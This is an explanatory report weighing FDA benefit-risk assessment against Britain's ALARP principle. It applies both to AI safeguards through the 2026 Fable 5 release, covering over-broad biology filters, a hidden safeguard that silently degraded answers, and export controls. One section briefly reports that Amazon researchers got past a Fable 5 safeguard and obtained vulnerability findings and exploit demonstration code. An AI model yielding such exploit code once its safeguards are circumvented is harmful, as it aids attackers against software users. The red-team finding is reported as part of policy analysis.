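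*The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* separates risks that people can quantify from "Knightian" uncertainty, where they have no quantifiable knowledge at all. Sampling error can be quantified, but whether busy clinics will keep up with blood tests is much closer to Knightian uncertainty. A narrow confidence interval can therefore make a drug look better understood than it is.

### Why rare harms escape trials

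Suppose a drug destroys the liver of 1 in every 10,000 people who take it, and the company tests it on 3,000 patients. The chance that none of them has the reaction is 0.9999^3,000, or about 74%, so the trial will probably not reveal the risk. If a million people then take the drug, it will destroy the livers of about 100.

Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how much a clean trial rules out. If each patient has a probability p of being harmed, the chance that none of n patients is harmed is (1 − p)^n. By convention, a trial without a single case excludes any rate that would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that result. The highest rate it fails to exclude is therefore the one for which:

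(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

| Patients, none of them harmed | Highest rate the trial fails to exclude |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A company would need to observe about 30,000 patients and find no cases to rule out a side effect rate of 1 in 10,000. Clozapine causes severe neutropenia much more often, in about 1% of patients, so a trial of 300 patients would have had a 95% chance of including at least one case.

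The rule describes what a trial can detect at best. It assumes that the participants resemble the people who will eventually take the drug, that the harm appears before the trial ends, that doctors recognise it, and that it has no other cause. Sudden liver failure is rare, so one case would stand out, but some patients in any large trial will have heart attacks whatever they are taking. Researchers would have to compare two enormous groups to find one extra heart attack per 10,000 people.

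### Risks that are only theoretical

A trial of 3,000 people can find no serious harms and still miss rare ones, and a reviewer could imagine dozens of these. For devices, the FDA generally doesn't weigh theoretical risks, which excludes most of the imagined harms. Valid scientific evidence must support both the existence of a risk and its characteristics, such as its severity. Isolated case reports, random experience, unsubstantiated opinions and reports with too little detail to evaluate don't normally qualify.

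The FDA can take a device's risk into account before it has hurt anyone. If engineers flex an implant until it snaps, the agency would consider that evidence of a fracture risk even if no patient's implant had broken. It may also consider weak evidence, such as a few alarming case reports, when deciding whether a device's safety is questionable, but a few reassuring reports cannot show that the device is safe.

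Without some rule of this kind, no device could be approved, since an opponent could always imagine one more way for it to kill people. The rule also stops manufacturers from outweighing a proven harm with a benefit they merely hope for. But a real danger gets no weight as a risk if it is too rare to have shown up in the trial or the laboratory. The FDA can make up for this by treating the size of the trial as a source of uncertainty and asking for more data, without claiming that any particular harm exists. The European assessors of Benlysta instead gave weight, at first, to harms that had not occurred in the trials.

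Leaving out theoretical risks makes most sense when harms occur one patient at a time, because doctors can notice the early cases and regulators can act on them. It would be much harder to defend for a catastrophe that nobody has yet observed.

### How need changes the standard

Therapeutic context affects how much doubt regulators accept, as well as how much risk. When a disease is so rare that only a small trial is possible, the FDA cares more about randomisation, blinding and adequate duration, partly out of respect for the patients who volunteer.

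The FDA cites accelerated approval as an example of accepting more uncertainty. It can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that researchers think will predict longer life or better health. The company then normally has to run a confirmatory trial to test that prediction.

The FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019) explains the agency's approach for devices. Reviewers consider how serious the illness is, whether a large trial is feasible and how much patients would gain from having the device earlier. They also consider how uncertain the evidence is for existing treatments, since it would be odd to demand far better evidence for a new device than there is for them.

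Congress has gone further for very small groups of patients. If a condition affects no more than 8,000 Americans a year, a manufacturer can apply for a humanitarian exemption from having to demonstrate a reasonable assurance that the device is effective. The device's probable benefit must still outweigh its risk. The law also restricts the manufacturer's profits and requires an ethics board to approve the device's use at each facility. The FDA thinks some of these restrictions may have discouraged manufacturers, and Congress has since relaxed a few of them.

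The agency illustrates the trade-off with a hypothetical device for a condition that has resisted treatment. Reviewers decide that at least 70% of patients must be treated successfully. In the trial the device succeeds in 74%, and the only question is how many patients the company needs in order to be confident that the true rate is above 70%. The answer depends on the significance level, which is the chance of passing a device whose true rate is only 70%:

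| Uncertainty accepted | Significance level | Patients needed | Data required after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5% | 535 | None for this reason |
| Modest | 5% | 385 | A modest study |
| High | 20% | 125 | Robust collection, for example through a registry |

With 125 patients, about 1 in 5 devices that just fell short of the standard would pass, compared with 1 in 40 under the conventional rule. The FDA stresses that the numbers are illustrations and that it would accept the highest level of uncertainty only rarely. Its calculations also leave out statistical power, the chance that a trial of an effective device will succeed, so a real study would need more patients.

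The table covers only the benefit, but a smaller trial also provides less evidence about harm. By the rule of three, a complication that never appeared among 535 patients could still affect up to about 0.6% of users, compared with 2.4% if the trial had only 125 patients. A device that takes the quicker route therefore reaches the market with weaker proof that it works, and an undetected complication could be about four times as common.

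### The evidence that comes after approval

A company that gets early approval has to finish the research later and may lose the approval if the results are bad. For devices, the law requires the FDA to consider approval on these terms before refusing a device because of doubts about its effectiveness. The FDA can make a further study a condition of approval, set a deadline for it, and require the company to tell doctors on the label that the study is under way.

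The FDA admits that these studies have proved difficult. Patients join a trial partly to get a treatment they can't get otherwise, and once the product is on sale they no longer need to. Companies also have less to gain from a study that can only support a product they already sell or end its sales, which may help explain why the makers of the drugs approved in 2008 left so many promised studies unfinished. The agency is more willing to rely on later evidence where a registry already records what happens to patients, because then nobody has to be recruited.

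For breakthrough devices, the FDA plans to schedule a meeting of outside advisers for soon after the data are due, and to cancel it if the results raise no questions. Depending on the advice, the agency could withdraw the device, restrict its sale or narrow its indication. It can also withdraw approval if the company never delivers the data.

*From Signal to Certainty*, an article arguing that drugs for chronic lung disease need more than one trial, describes two recent drugs that were approved on uncertain evidence and later left the market. Aducanumab received accelerated approval for Alzheimer's disease in 2021, although the evidence that it worked was controversial. The company withdrew it in 2024 after ending the confirmatory trial. The FDA approved the other drug, for the fatal nerve disease ALS, in 2022. A larger trial then found that the drug did no better than a placebo on function,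 survival or quality of life, and it left the market in 2024.

The ALS decision was not necessarily a mistake. People with a fatal disease had two years' access to a drug that might have helped, and then a trial showed that it didn't. Had the drug worked, many of them would have lost their only chance of benefiting if they had been made to wait for that trial. A policy of early approval has to be judged on all the drugs it lets through, including the ones that work. The aducanumab decision is more troubling because the trial that should have settled whether the drug worked ended early.

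### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a product that is ineffective or harmful, or refuse one that is good. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* calls these Type I and Type II errors, borrowing the terms from statistics. For a given trial, a stricter standard makes the first error less likely and the second more likely.

Many economists and some doctors argue that regulators give more weight to the harm from approving a bad drug than to the harm from refusing a good one. People harmed by a bad drug can be identified from their medical records, and they can sue. When a regulator refuses a good drug, patients die of the disease they already had, and neither they nor their families know that a drug could have saved them. A bad approval can also be discovered later because people are taking the drug, whereas a refused drug usually produces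 no more evidence.

*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an article about the cost of delay, cites two early attempts to measure this second kind of error. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman studied a 1962 law that required companies to prove their drugs worked. He found that it had greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety, and had left consumers worse off overall. A year later William Wardell described a "drug lag", in which new drugs reached Americans later than patients in other developed countries. Both studies show that excessive caution can do serious harm, but they are more than 50 years old and predate accelerated approval, so they can't establish how cautious the FDA is now.

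### Fitting the threshold to the disease

Drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that doesn't work, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) estimated the threshold that would do patients the least total harm for different diseases. It was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By their estimate, the usual standard is about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

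An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), also titled *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method. They assume that a drug entering the trial is equally likely to work or to be useless with side effects, and add up the harm in each case:

Expected harm = ½ × (αNc₁ + nc₁) + ½ × (βNc₂ + γnNc₂)

Here N is the number of people with the disease and n is the number who receive the drug in the trial, with an equal number in the comparison group. The chance of approving a useless drug is α, and the chance of refusing a good one is β. The harm to each patient from a useless drug is c₁, and the harm from going without a good one is c₂. The last term covers delay, because each extra participant lengthens the trial and slightly delays a good drug for everyone else (γ is 0.00004). A computer finds the threshold and trial size that make the total smallest.

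The researchers estimated c₁, the harm per patient of approving a useless drug, from the average burden of side effects from medical treatment in the United States, which was 0.07 on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. For c₂, the harm per patient of refusing a good drug, they used the severity of the disease itself, combining deaths and disability. This was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Refusing a good drug was therefore about ten times as bad as approving a useless one for pancreatic cancer, but slightly less bad for prostate cancer.

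In the 2015 version the best threshold for pancreatic cancer was 27.9%, with 1,027 patients in each group. Applying the usual threshold to a trial of the same size gives the following:

| Threshold | Chance of approving a useless drug | Chance of refusing a good drug | Expected harm from both errors, per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 19% | 6.9 |
| 27.9% | 27.9% | 1.2% | 1.4 |

The last column gives harm in units equivalent to one death. The looser threshold lets through eleven times as many useless drugs, but it misses so few good ones that total harm falls by about four-fifths.

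These results depend heavily on the inputs. The model sets c₂ equal to the severity of the whole disease, so it assumes that every good drug is a cure. The best threshold for pancreatic cancer would be about 4% if a good drug relieved only a tenth of the burden, or if it were a cure but only one candidate in ten worked, instead of one in two. Montazerhodjat and Lo defend the even odds by arguing that researchers should run a randomised trial only when they are genuinely unsure which treatment is better. The conclusion that the threshold should be looser for deadlier diseases is much more reliable than the 28% figure.

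### The replies

Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Should we accept higher p values than 0.05 for new cancer drugs?*, responded to a companion paper that applied the method to cancer trials. Their 0.05 threshold covers both benefit and harm, so it is equivalent to the usual 2.5% threshold for benefit alone. They argued that the threshold is just one of the sources of uncertainty about cancer drugs, and that it alone has stayed constant while the others already favour the companies.

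A third of cancer drugs reportedly win approval without a comparison group, and two-thirds win it on surrogate endpoints. For 45% of the surrogates the FDA used, no study had checked whether they tracked survival. Trial participants are younger and healthier than most patients, and companies sometimes test a new drug against an old one that doctors have largely abandoned. Even the real gains tend to be small. Across 71 consecutive approvals for solid tumours, the median improvement in survival was 2.1 months, which can easily disappear in older and frailer patients.

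That last figure weakens the case for a very loose threshold, since it suggests that missing a typical good drug harms a patient far less than the disease as a whole does. Kemp and Prasad's other points are about the quality of trials. The true error rate is 28% only if the trial is unbiased and measures something that matters, and combining a looser threshold with a poor surrogate could let through far more useless drugs than the formula predicts. But they do not estimate how many patients would miss a good drug under the present standard, and their evidence supports demanding better trials at least as strongly as it supports keeping the threshold at 2.5%.

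A different objection is that a looser threshold would change which drugs companies test. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical $10 million trial that passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to lose $5 million by running the trial, so it doesn't run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to make $40 million. If companies tested 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the drugs that passed would be useless. Cutting the chance of passing a useless drug to 0.5% would make testing one unprofitable again.

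In that example, a 28% threshold would make it worth testing a useless drug if approval were worth more than about $36 million, compared with $400 million at a 2.5% threshold. The model overstates the problem to the extent that companies rarely know their drug is useless before they test it, though they often have a good idea of the odds. Considering incentives does not always favour a stricter threshold. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) uses a similarly simplified model and finds that the FDA should loosen its threshold in one case.

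Approval is also worth more to a company the longer its product stays on sale. A company has less reason to gamble on a weak candidate if it expects a confirmatory trial to end sales within two years, as happened with the ALS drug, than if it expects the trial to stall and revenue to continue for many more years. A regulator that cannot get studies finished after approval therefore has good reason to be stricter before approval.

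## How does benefit-risk assessment differ from ALARP?

Medicines regulators decide whether a company may sell a product. British safety law usually applies once someone is already running a mine, a factory or a railway, and requires them to keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats the phrase as equivalent to "so far as is reasonably practicable", the wording in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974.

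### The test in Edwards

The Court of Appeal defined "reasonably practicable" in 1949 in Edwards v National Coal Board, a personal-injury case about a road in a coal mine. The Coal Mines Act 1911 made the mine's owner responsible for securing the roof and sides of such roads. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by the British advice charity CASCAIDr, an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that preventing the failure had not been reasonably practicable.

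Lord Justice Asquith described a test that compares the risk with the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The court excuses the owner only if the owner proves a "gross disproportion" between them, so that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says that applying ALARP is not the same as balancing costs and benefits, because the presumption is that the company will adopt a safety measure unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would obviously be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not.

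Most decisions are less clear, but companies rarely have to calculate anything. They follow good practice, meaning standards that HSE has recognised after discussion with employers, unions and others. A company that wants to do something different has to show that its alternative works at least as well. If a few firms adopt an unusually strict standard, the others do not have to copy them unless HSE recognises it as good practice. If a new technology has no good practice to follow, the company has to compare risk and sacrifice directly.

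HSE counts the cost of installing, running and maintaining the measure as part of the sacrifice, along with any lost output, for example if a guard slows a machine. Savings from the measure reduce the sacrifice. The company's ability to pay doesn't matter, because HSE wants the same standard for rich and struggling firms.

The legal basis for this is weaker than the confident wording suggests. SHP, a trade magazine for safety professionals, notes that Edwards was not a criminal case and came before the 1974 Act. HSE says the courts have given little guidance on what the test means. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but it did not intend to change the principles of its wider framework for deciding which risks are tolerable.

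### How far the scale tilts

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a safety measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, the costs can exceed the benefits and the company may still have to adopt the measure. HSE compares them with a ratio:

Disproportion = cost of the measure ÷ value of the risk it removes

A company can refuse the measure only if this ratio exceeds a limit called the disproportion factor. In Edwards, Lord Justice Tucker said that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. HSE infers that the limit should rise with the risk, though it admits that no authoritative case settles the point.

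HSE has no formula for how far a safety measure's cost must exceed its benefit before the measure is no longer required, but some of its specialists use rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE gave to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987. For risks to workers, the limit was a cost of up to 3 times the benefit. For risks to the public, it was 2 times the benefit when the risk was low and 10 times when it was high.

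HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years. Each year it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. The last column below is the product of the number of casualties, the value of preventing one, the yearly chance of an explosion and the 25 years.

| Casualties | Number | Value of preventing one | Value over 25 years |
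|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending up to £9,283 to eliminate the risk. HSE thinks a disproportion factor above 10 is unlikely here, so spending about £93,000 might be reasonably practicable. If a measure cost £50,000, the company would have to adopt it unless it could justify a factor below about 5.4.

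Uncertainty further strengthens the case for adopting a safety measure under ALARP. HSE warns that estimates in these analyses can be out by a factor of 3 or more. Suppose a measure at the same plant costs £200,000, which is about 22 times its benefit and looks grossly disproportionate. If an explosion is three times as likely as the company thinks, the benefit is about £28,000 and the ratio falls to about 7. HSE would not find the company's refusal to adopt the measure compelling unless the company had based it on the cautious estimate.

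### Three regions of risk

On its own, the ALARP test would let a very dangerous activity continue once any further safety measure would be grossly disproportionate. HSE therefore uses the test within a broader framework, set out in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), that divides risks into three regions.

HSE regards risks in the unacceptable region as too high whatever the benefits. The operator must reduce the risk or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. For example, Britain banned the industrial chemical 2-naphthylamine because it causes cancer and its physical properties make exposure very hard to control.

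In the tolerable region, people put up with a risk for the sake of benefits such as jobs, cheaper goods or electricity, even if not everyone would happily accept it. They do so on the understanding that the operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically.

Risks in the broadly acceptable region are so small that people treat similar ones as trivial in daily life. HSE does not usually press for further action, but the operator must still take any reasonably practicable measure.

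For the risk of death, HSE suggests the following boundaries:

| Person at risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| Member of the public on whom others impose the risk | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

HSE also proposes to treat the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if the accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation links its decisions to the same framework (ONR 2017).

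HSE describes the numbers as guidelines and says the upper limits rarely matter. Even in mining and quarrying, the death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 14,600. Public concern often matters more. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure activity centres, although few people had died in such activities before.

Medicine has no fixed upper limit on risk like the one in ALARP. Surgery for the FDA's hypothetical implant carries a 1% risk of death, ten times the yearly limit for workers, and the FDA would probably approve it. The difference is justified because a patient can refuse the implant, and if she accepts it, she is the one who may get the relief. HSE sets a stricter limit for people who did not choose the risk and may get little in return.

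### The two rules side by side

| | Benefit-risk assessment | ALARP |
|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | A whole product in a stated use | One more safety measure |
| What goes on the scales | The product's benefits against its harms | The risk the measure removes against the money, time and trouble it takes |
| Tilt | No fixed tilt; the tolerance for risk depends on the therapeutic context | Towards safety, and more so as the risk rises |
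| What the company must prove | That the benefits outweigh the risks | That the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate |
| Who decides | The regulator, before the product goes on sale | The company, then inspectors, and finally the courts |
| When the question reopens | When new evidence or new treatments change the balance | When knowledge or technology changes, and at periodic reviews |
| Poorly understood risks | The FDA generally leaves out theoretical risks of devices | HSE gives more weight to the possible consequences as uncertainty grows |

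Under both rules the company has to supply the evidence, but a drug company that cannot show its drug is worth the risk has to keep it off the market, while a factory owner who cannot show that a guard is too costly has to fit it.

The contrast is greater for safety measures on drugs, where the FDA has to justify adding a patient registry. Under ALARP, a British company has to justify leaving a safety measure out.

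Under ALARP, the company is the first to judge safety measures it would have to pay for, which tempts it to undervalue safety. ALARP partly makes up for this by tilting the comparison toward safety and putting the burden of proof on the company. In some hazardous industries, the company must also submit a safety case to HSE. AI developers who set their own filters are in a similar position to these companies, because they bear part of the cost of a safeguard and mostly decide for themselves how strict to make it.

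Reopening the question can lead HSE to accept looser controls, if sound evidence shows that a hazard is much less dangerous than people thought and the risk is still as low as reasonably practicable. HSE also accepts that an old plant may remain more dangerous than a new one, because adding a safety feature later can cost far more than designing it in.

HSE's treatment of uncertainty is a better starting point than the FDA's for a catastrophe that nobody has yet observed. When the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, HSE assumes it will happen and focuses on the consequences. Companies normally need to consider only reasonably foreseeable events, but at a major chemical site they may also have to plan for a severe earthquake.

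If a company assumes that a catastrophe will happen, almost any safety measure looks worthwhile, including one that makes the product useless. HSE's approach gives good reason not to ignore an unproven danger, but it does not show how much to give up because of it.

### When the rules give opposite answers

A product can pass a benefit-risk assessment even though the company has left out a cheap safety measure. For example, a pump that lets patients take a strong painkiller at home might spare thousands of people a long hospital stay, while a few take an accidental overdose. A £5 alarm would prevent most of the overdoses. Even without the alarm, the pump's benefits may clearly outweigh its risks, but ALARP would require the company to fit it.

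Under the FDA's worksheet for devices, a device can pass even if its risks could be reduced further, because reviewers can find in its favour before they reach the question about reducing risks. In practice the difference from ALARP is smaller, since the FDA expects companies to have reduced the risks during design. A reviewer who noticed that a device lacked a useful alarm, for example, would probably ask about it.

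ALARP can also require a measure that takes away more benefit than harm. For every 100 patients, cutting the dose of the invented joint-pain drug from 20 mg to 10 mg took relief away from 26 and prevented one serious bleed. If a bleed were as bad as five people losing their relief, the lower dose would do about five times as much harm as good, but ALARP with a disproportion factor of 10 would still require it.

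That assumes the lost relief counts as part of the sacrifice. Otherwise, the company would have to keep cutting the dose as long as each cut made the drug a little safer, until the drug no longer worked.

The tilt is easiest to defend when one party profits from a danger that another faces. A mine owner saves money by leaving a roof unsecured, while the miners may die under it. Requiring the owner to spend several times the calculated value of the risk helps protect the miners from an owner who might undervalue their lives. With the joint-pain drug, the patients who would lose the relief are the same ones who would avoid the bleeding, so the tilt makes them worse off.

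HSE does not apply its usual bias in favor of safety measures when a measure itself puts people in danger. For example, builders sometimes attach platforms to scaffolding to catch falling objects. These protect people below, but the scaffolders who put them up may fall. If the risk to the scaffolders, when properly controlled, is greater than the risk the platforms remove, HSE says the company should not use them, even if the difference is not gross.

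A safeguard that keeps people from medical treatment could arguably be judged in the same way, since going untreated is also a danger to health. But HSE requires a company to consider only the risks it can control. In HSE's example, a railway that raises its fares does not have to consider that some passengers might switch to cars, which are more dangerous. HSE sees that as a matter for the government.

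Patients who never started clozapine because of the paperwork are in much the same position as the passengers who switched to cars. A manufacturer following HSE's guidance might have left these patients out of its assessment, although the FDA's advisers were worried about barriers to treatment. A benefit-risk assessment accounts for this kind of harm more fully.

### Rivals or successive steps

Benefit-risk assessment and ALARP may seem to conflict less if regulators use them one after the other, first deciding whether to allow an activity and then how safe to make it. HSE's framework works roughly like this. Benefits help explain why people tolerate an activity at all, and ALARP determines what the operator must do to make it safer. If the benefits cannot justify the risks, HSE has to consider a ban. When it weighs a ban or new regulation, it also counts what consumers would lose, such as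 convenience and choice.

HSE's guidance for inspectors makes a similar distinction. In rare cases, a business cannot achieve its basic purpose without a particular dangerous design. HSE says that, depending on the law and the circumstances, it could not then stop the business from going ahead by rejecting the design. It could only require the company to make the design as safe as reasonably practicable.

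European device law also requires manufacturers both to reduce risks and to show a favourable balance of benefits and risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) makes the same distinction for AI, between risk evaluation, in which an organisation decides whether a risk is acceptable, and risk mitigation, in which it reduces the risk until it is.

The order is less strict in practice because the answer to one question can depend on the other. If the FDA had first considered clozapine without blood monitoring, it might have refused the drug and never asked how to make it safer. Regulators therefore have to consider a product together with the safeguards it could have, and return to the first question if those safeguards change.

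The rules also overlap. Medicines regulators still use benefit-risk reasoning after they have decided to allow a drug, to compare doses, narrow an indication or decide whether a registry is worth the trouble. On these questions of how safe to make the product, the two rules are alternatives. Benefit-risk assessment compares what a measure takes away with the harm it prevents on roughly equal terms, while ALARP tilts the comparison towards safety.

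An AI developer faces that choice when it has decided to release a model but still has to set how strict its biology filter is. A disproportion factor of 1 would give lost work and prevented harm equal weight, much as a medicines regulator does when it compares two doses. The developer could use a factor near 1 for small harms and a higher one for harms that could kill many people, as long as it stated both factors and counted the lost work as part of the sacrifice.

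## What do AI safeguards take away, and who weighs the loss?

Anthropic had to decide how strict its filters should be when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It changed them three times in the next two months, so the release is a good example of what a safeguard can take away and who decides whether the loss is justified.

Anthropic's launch announcement described one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, came with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. Claude Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of vetted users. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request to Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time, and the app notified the user. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5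 got a refusal for flagged requests unless they had set up a fallback.

### Why biology came off worst

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, it blocked most questions about biology and chemistry because it was no longer certain the narrow block was enough. It worried about well-funded attackers, and the new model was better at practical science.

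Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report published with Mythos 5, describes an exercise that provides some of the evidence. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, were each paired with an expert in using AI. Each pair had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three generalist teams produced better plans than all three specialist teams. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

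The sample was only six teams, and the time saved is the graders' estimate because no team did the task without AI. The comparison also overstates what a blocked biologist loses, because she could still use a weaker model. But the exercise shows why it was hard to decide what the filter should block, since the same ability could help someone protect a crop or design a pathogen.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the world-leading specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon, but said this judgement was much less clear than for its earlier models. It thought the new classifiers significantly reduced the risk but did not estimate by how much.

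### The share of use affected

At launch, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session is one continuous stretch of use and may contain many queries. Some press reports have given 0.05% of queries, a figure that does not appear in the launch announcement. Both figures could be true. If a typical session had 100 queries and safeguards flagged one query in 5% of sessions, they would flag 0.05% of all queries.

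The session figure is the appropriate one because a single fallback can affect everything after it. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and that the original request may then trigger the filter again if it is still in the conversation.

The 5% came from early data and covered all the filters together, so it doesn't show how much of the total was due to biology. It is also a poor guide to how the loss fell on different people. If biologists account for 30 of every 1,000 sessions, and the filter fires in all of those and in 20 of the other 970, the overall rate is 5%. But biologists are blocked every time, and everyone else about 2% of the time.

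*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, which reproduces reporting by The Register, quotes a complaint from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, that Fable 5 fell back on the first turn of essentially every session on his account. In one session, he had typed only "hello!", and he said that no files had been loaded. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier conversations, so a user can trigger them without typing anything about biology.

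The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports that other users had harmless requests flagged and sessions stopped mid-task. These complaints can't show how common the problem was, but they show that Fable 5 was close to useless for some people, which can't be seen from the average.

### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard against people using it to build rival frontier models. The model would still answer their requests, but less well, and Anthropic would not tell them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equal protections.

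AI researchers were furious. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes Nathan Lambert calling the policy "appalling" and Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, calling it "shockingly hostile". Within two days, Anthropic agreed to send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it already did in biology. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff".

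In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic explained that it hid the safeguard because people can probe one they can see, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be aimed more narrowly, with very few false positives. The hidden version may well have affected fewer honest users than the visible one, which Anthropic warned might produce more false positives at first.

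The count leaves out the harm that secrecy does to the people affected. A researcher who doesn't know that a weaker model has answered may trust a bad answer, or abandon a good idea because Fable 5 seemed unable to make it work. If told, the researcher could check the answer more carefully or go to another company. A pharmacist who filled prescriptions with weaker pills without changing the label would do the same kind of harm. Nobody outside Anthropic could have measured the loss, because the poor answers would have looked like the best the model could do.

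### Eighteen days without the model

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to keep foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it cut off all users. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

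The order came after officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the weakness. Anthropic spent the next two weeks checking the report with Amazon and the government. It found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

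If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 removed almost no risk of this kind, because an attacker could have used one of the other models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Officials also had to act before anyone had done the tests, and could not have known on 12 June that the technique would not lead to anything worse. A short suspension while experts check is easier to defend than a permanent one. Still, everyone lost the model, including people who had never asked it about software security, because the order was based on nationality and the company could not sort users by it.

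Programmers still lost some use of the model after it came back. Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company deliberately sets its filters to catch some probably innocent requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it calls this a safety margin. For Fable 5, it had already made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

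### The August revision

On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower biology filter. It had rewritten the rules used to train the classifier, describing harmless uses in detail, and had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful requests and research with both harmless and harmful uses. In the company's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

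People can now use Fable 5 much more easily to study biology or ask about their symptoms and blood tests, and doctors and nurses can get more help with clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. The October version of the help page lists similar limits for Fable 5.1, the September successor, and does not recommend either model for professional biology research or drug development.

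Fallbacks can fall by 85% while the loss to users falls by much less. Suppose that of every 100 biology fallbacks before August, 85 were on everyday questions, where the weaker model's answer took the user an extra minute, and 15 came from researchers who each lost an eight-hour working day. The total loss would be 7,285 minutes, and removing all 85 everyday fallbacks would cut it by about 1%. The real numbers could be very different, but the change mostly helped people with everyday questions and did not help professional researchers.

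Anthropic's announcement also gives a figure for the blocks it removed but none for how many dangerous requests the new classifier would miss compared with the old one. When the FDA considers loosening the controls on a drug, its reviewers ask how many more patients would be harmed. Anthropic says that dangerous requests "generally trigger" the new classifier, which could mean no change at all or a small but important one.

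### Access for vetted users

Anthropic also decides what to allow partly by who is asking, which resembles restricted distribution of a drug. Mythos 5 went first to the cyber defenders and infrastructure companies in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic had released Mythos Preview. Anthropic planned a similar programme for a small number of biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity safeguards left in place.

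Life sciences organisations can now apply for verification to use Anthropic's most capable models in their research, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains. This could restore most of the capability that a pharmaceutical company loses to safeguards. A student or independent researcher would probably find it harder to qualify, since the programme is for organisations. Vetting also creates a risk, because a dishonest employee of a verified company would face fewer obstacles than an unverified user.

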